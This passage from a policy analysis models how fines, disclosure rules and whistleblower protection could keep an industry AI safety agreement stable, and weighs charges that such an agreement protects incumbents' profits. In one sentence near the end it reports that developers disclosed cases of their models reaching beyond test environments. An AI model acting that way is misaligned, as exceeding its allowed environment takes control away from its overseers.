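| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Serious incidents reported within 15 days, changes to frameworks published within 30 | Protection for employees who report dangers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incidents reported within 72 hours | A state office to oversee developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
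| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Serious incidents reported without undue delay | The European Commission can demand documents and examine models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose the payoff of 10 a year in the running example represents a fifth of a developer's revenue. For a company of Anthropic's size, with revenue of just under $70 billion a year, 10 is then about $14 billion. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would lengthen the tolerable lag by about half an hour. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, or an F of 1.5, and would lengthen the tolerable lag by six weeks, which is enough for reviews twice a year, with a lag of 15 months, to sustain the floor. With yearly reviews, sustaining the floor would require a fine of about 17% of revenue.

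These figures assume that the authorities always find the breach and collect the fine when rivals respond. With only an even chance of a fine, the maximum European penalty would add about three weeks instead of six. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. If Europe supplied a fifth of a developer's payoff, permanently losing that market would deter a cut that the Commission stopped within about six months, even if rivals never retaliated.

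California's law works more through disclosure than through fines. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that secretly falls below its own standard breaks the law. A company may still lower its standard if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. An honest company's rivals would learn of a planned cut within a month, and if they took three more months to respond, the total lag would be only four months. A company willing to risk the $1 million fine could keep the cut secret.

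Employees make that secrecy harder to keep. In the earlier example, each person had a 1% chance of revealing a cut. If legal protection doubled that to 2%, the chance that at least one person would reveal it would rise from 10% to 18% with ten people and from 63% to 87% with a hundred.

Incident reports are due quickly, but they go to the government, which limits how much they help rivals. California's public summaries are anonymous, so a rival may learn that something went wrong but not which company was responsible. A regulator that can impose only a small fine would do more for a self-enforcing floor by publishing a verdict on each developer.

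Investigations can improve the evidence but may also make companies less open. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and the agency plans to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog critical of the Accord. Executives would find it harder to mislead investigators under oath than to mislead investors. But if investigators can demand whatever an independent evaluator has seen, a company may show the evaluator less.

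More far-reaching rules were still only proposals in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and an updated bill in Congress for a federal floor on AI legislation. Monitors with a legal right of entry would resemble embedded evaluators whom a company could not send away.

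### Does a stable agreement protect safety or profits?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the dispute is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

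AI Central applies the objection to the Accord. It argues that the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so if Congress turned the four layers into law, the companies would have written rules they already met, while smaller competitors would have to pay to build everything from scratch. The December deadlines cast some doubt on the claim that nothing would change for the signatories. They have until the end of the month to hire auditors, which suggests that some don't have them yet.

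The objection matters for stability because profits from weak competition can hold an agreement together as well as a penalty can. In the running example, suppose that barriers to new competitors raise each member's payoff under the floor from 10 to 12, and that the barriers disappear if the agreement collapses. The tolerable lag then grows from 14 months to 22, exactly as it would with a fine of 10 on any developer caught cutting. However, customers pay for the extra profits every year, and would do so even if the floor required no useful safety work.

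The Accord gives little protection of this kind. It binds only its signatories, and the Cato Institute warns that a new laboratory could ignore it and face no clear consequence. It would burden outsiders if a legislature codified it or courts came to treat it as the standard of reasonable care. The Cato Institute thinks the courts could do this, but slowly. It also objects that smaller companies have no part in setting the standards.

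Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small developers. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that train very large models and have revenue above $500 million. Without such a threshold, an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $200 million, but 0.03% of Anthropic's. A fee proportional to size would have a similar effect, as would free access to the leading developers' testing tools.

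The dangers are also real, whoever profits from the response. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments. These cases answer the charge that the companies invented a risk to keep competitors out, but the companies may still have chosen the remedy that suits them.

Gomez wrote that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Paris call two months later. He objected to a safety floor that the largest companies design alone. An Authority that published the evidence behind its standards, and gave smaller developers and outside experts a majority of votes on them, would meet much of that objection. The leading companies' response to these terms would also help show their motives, because a company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to accept them.
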